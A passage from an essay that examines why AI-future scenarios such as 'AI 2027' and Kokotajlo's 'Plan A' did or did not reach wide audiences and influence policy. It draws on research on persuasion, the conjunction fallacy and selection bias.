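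This fits the success of a frightening scenario, but it doesn't explain much about Plan A. Berger and Milkman also found that awe helped about as much as anger, and that positive articles did better than negative ones overall. By that standard, a future of abundance and robot-built houses should have some appeal. Semafor's columnist wondered whether the optimistic message might sell better. Kokotajlo answered that his group had aimed at careful analysis, not persuasion, and would probably annoy many people with "clumsy framing".

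An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests that details make a prediction more convincing. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because it also requires an invasion.

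"AI 2027" has so many details that readers may find its overall path more probable than they should. Kokotajlo reasonably argues that working through a plan step by step exposes problems that a vague proposal would hide, as it did with his own Plan A. He told Lawfare in August that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in Plan A before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first and would make the deal easier to get. Writing a scenario can help its authors in this way, but the scenario can still make readers too confident.

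A report's effect on readers may also fade. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, said that AI 2027 gave him about two hours of dark thoughts about the future before his job and children took over and he set it aside. AI 2027 itself predicted limited public alarm, with only 4% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll.

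None of these comparisons can isolate one cause. The table has seven works, there are at least as many possible explanations, and the explanations tend to occur together, since a team that can pay for a good website can usually get interviews too. The two famous works were also included because they became famous. A fairer test would start with every manifesto that launched with its own website and a podcast interview. If, hypothetically, there were 40 and only two reached a wide audience, a good launch would seem to explain little of their success.

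### Reach and influence

Vance read "AI 2027", which is the most striking fact about its reach but little evidence that it affected policy. The Trump administration later became more concerned about AI safety, but by then the government was also dealing with Anthropic's powerful Mythos models, and nobody can say how much a scenario from the previous year contributed. "AI 2027" also made no recommendations, so there is no proposal to trace through government.

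Few essays by former lab staff have changed what companies do as visibly as METR's 2023 description of responsible scaling policies. METR wrote it mainly for AI developers, who did not need podcast publicity to find it. Within about eight months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such policies, and state laws later built on the practice. The companies have since weakened some of their promises.

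Kokotajlo's 2021 post had a similar but smaller effect. OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it, and Alexander presents this as a sign that the company had noticed how well he forecast. A few readers at one company were enough to get him the job, and his experience there later informed "AI 2027".

Some people doubt that long scenarios reach the readers who matter. In a forum thread that Tremlett started about Plan A (*AI 2040*, 2026), one commenter had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for", given how little politicians know or care about such things. Kokotajlo conceded to Axios that his audience would probably not listen, but thought it was still good to recommend what would actually help. Later that month, more than 1,000 lab employees called for some of the same things by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Kokotajlo called the statement really encouraging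 but did not claim that Plan A had caused it.
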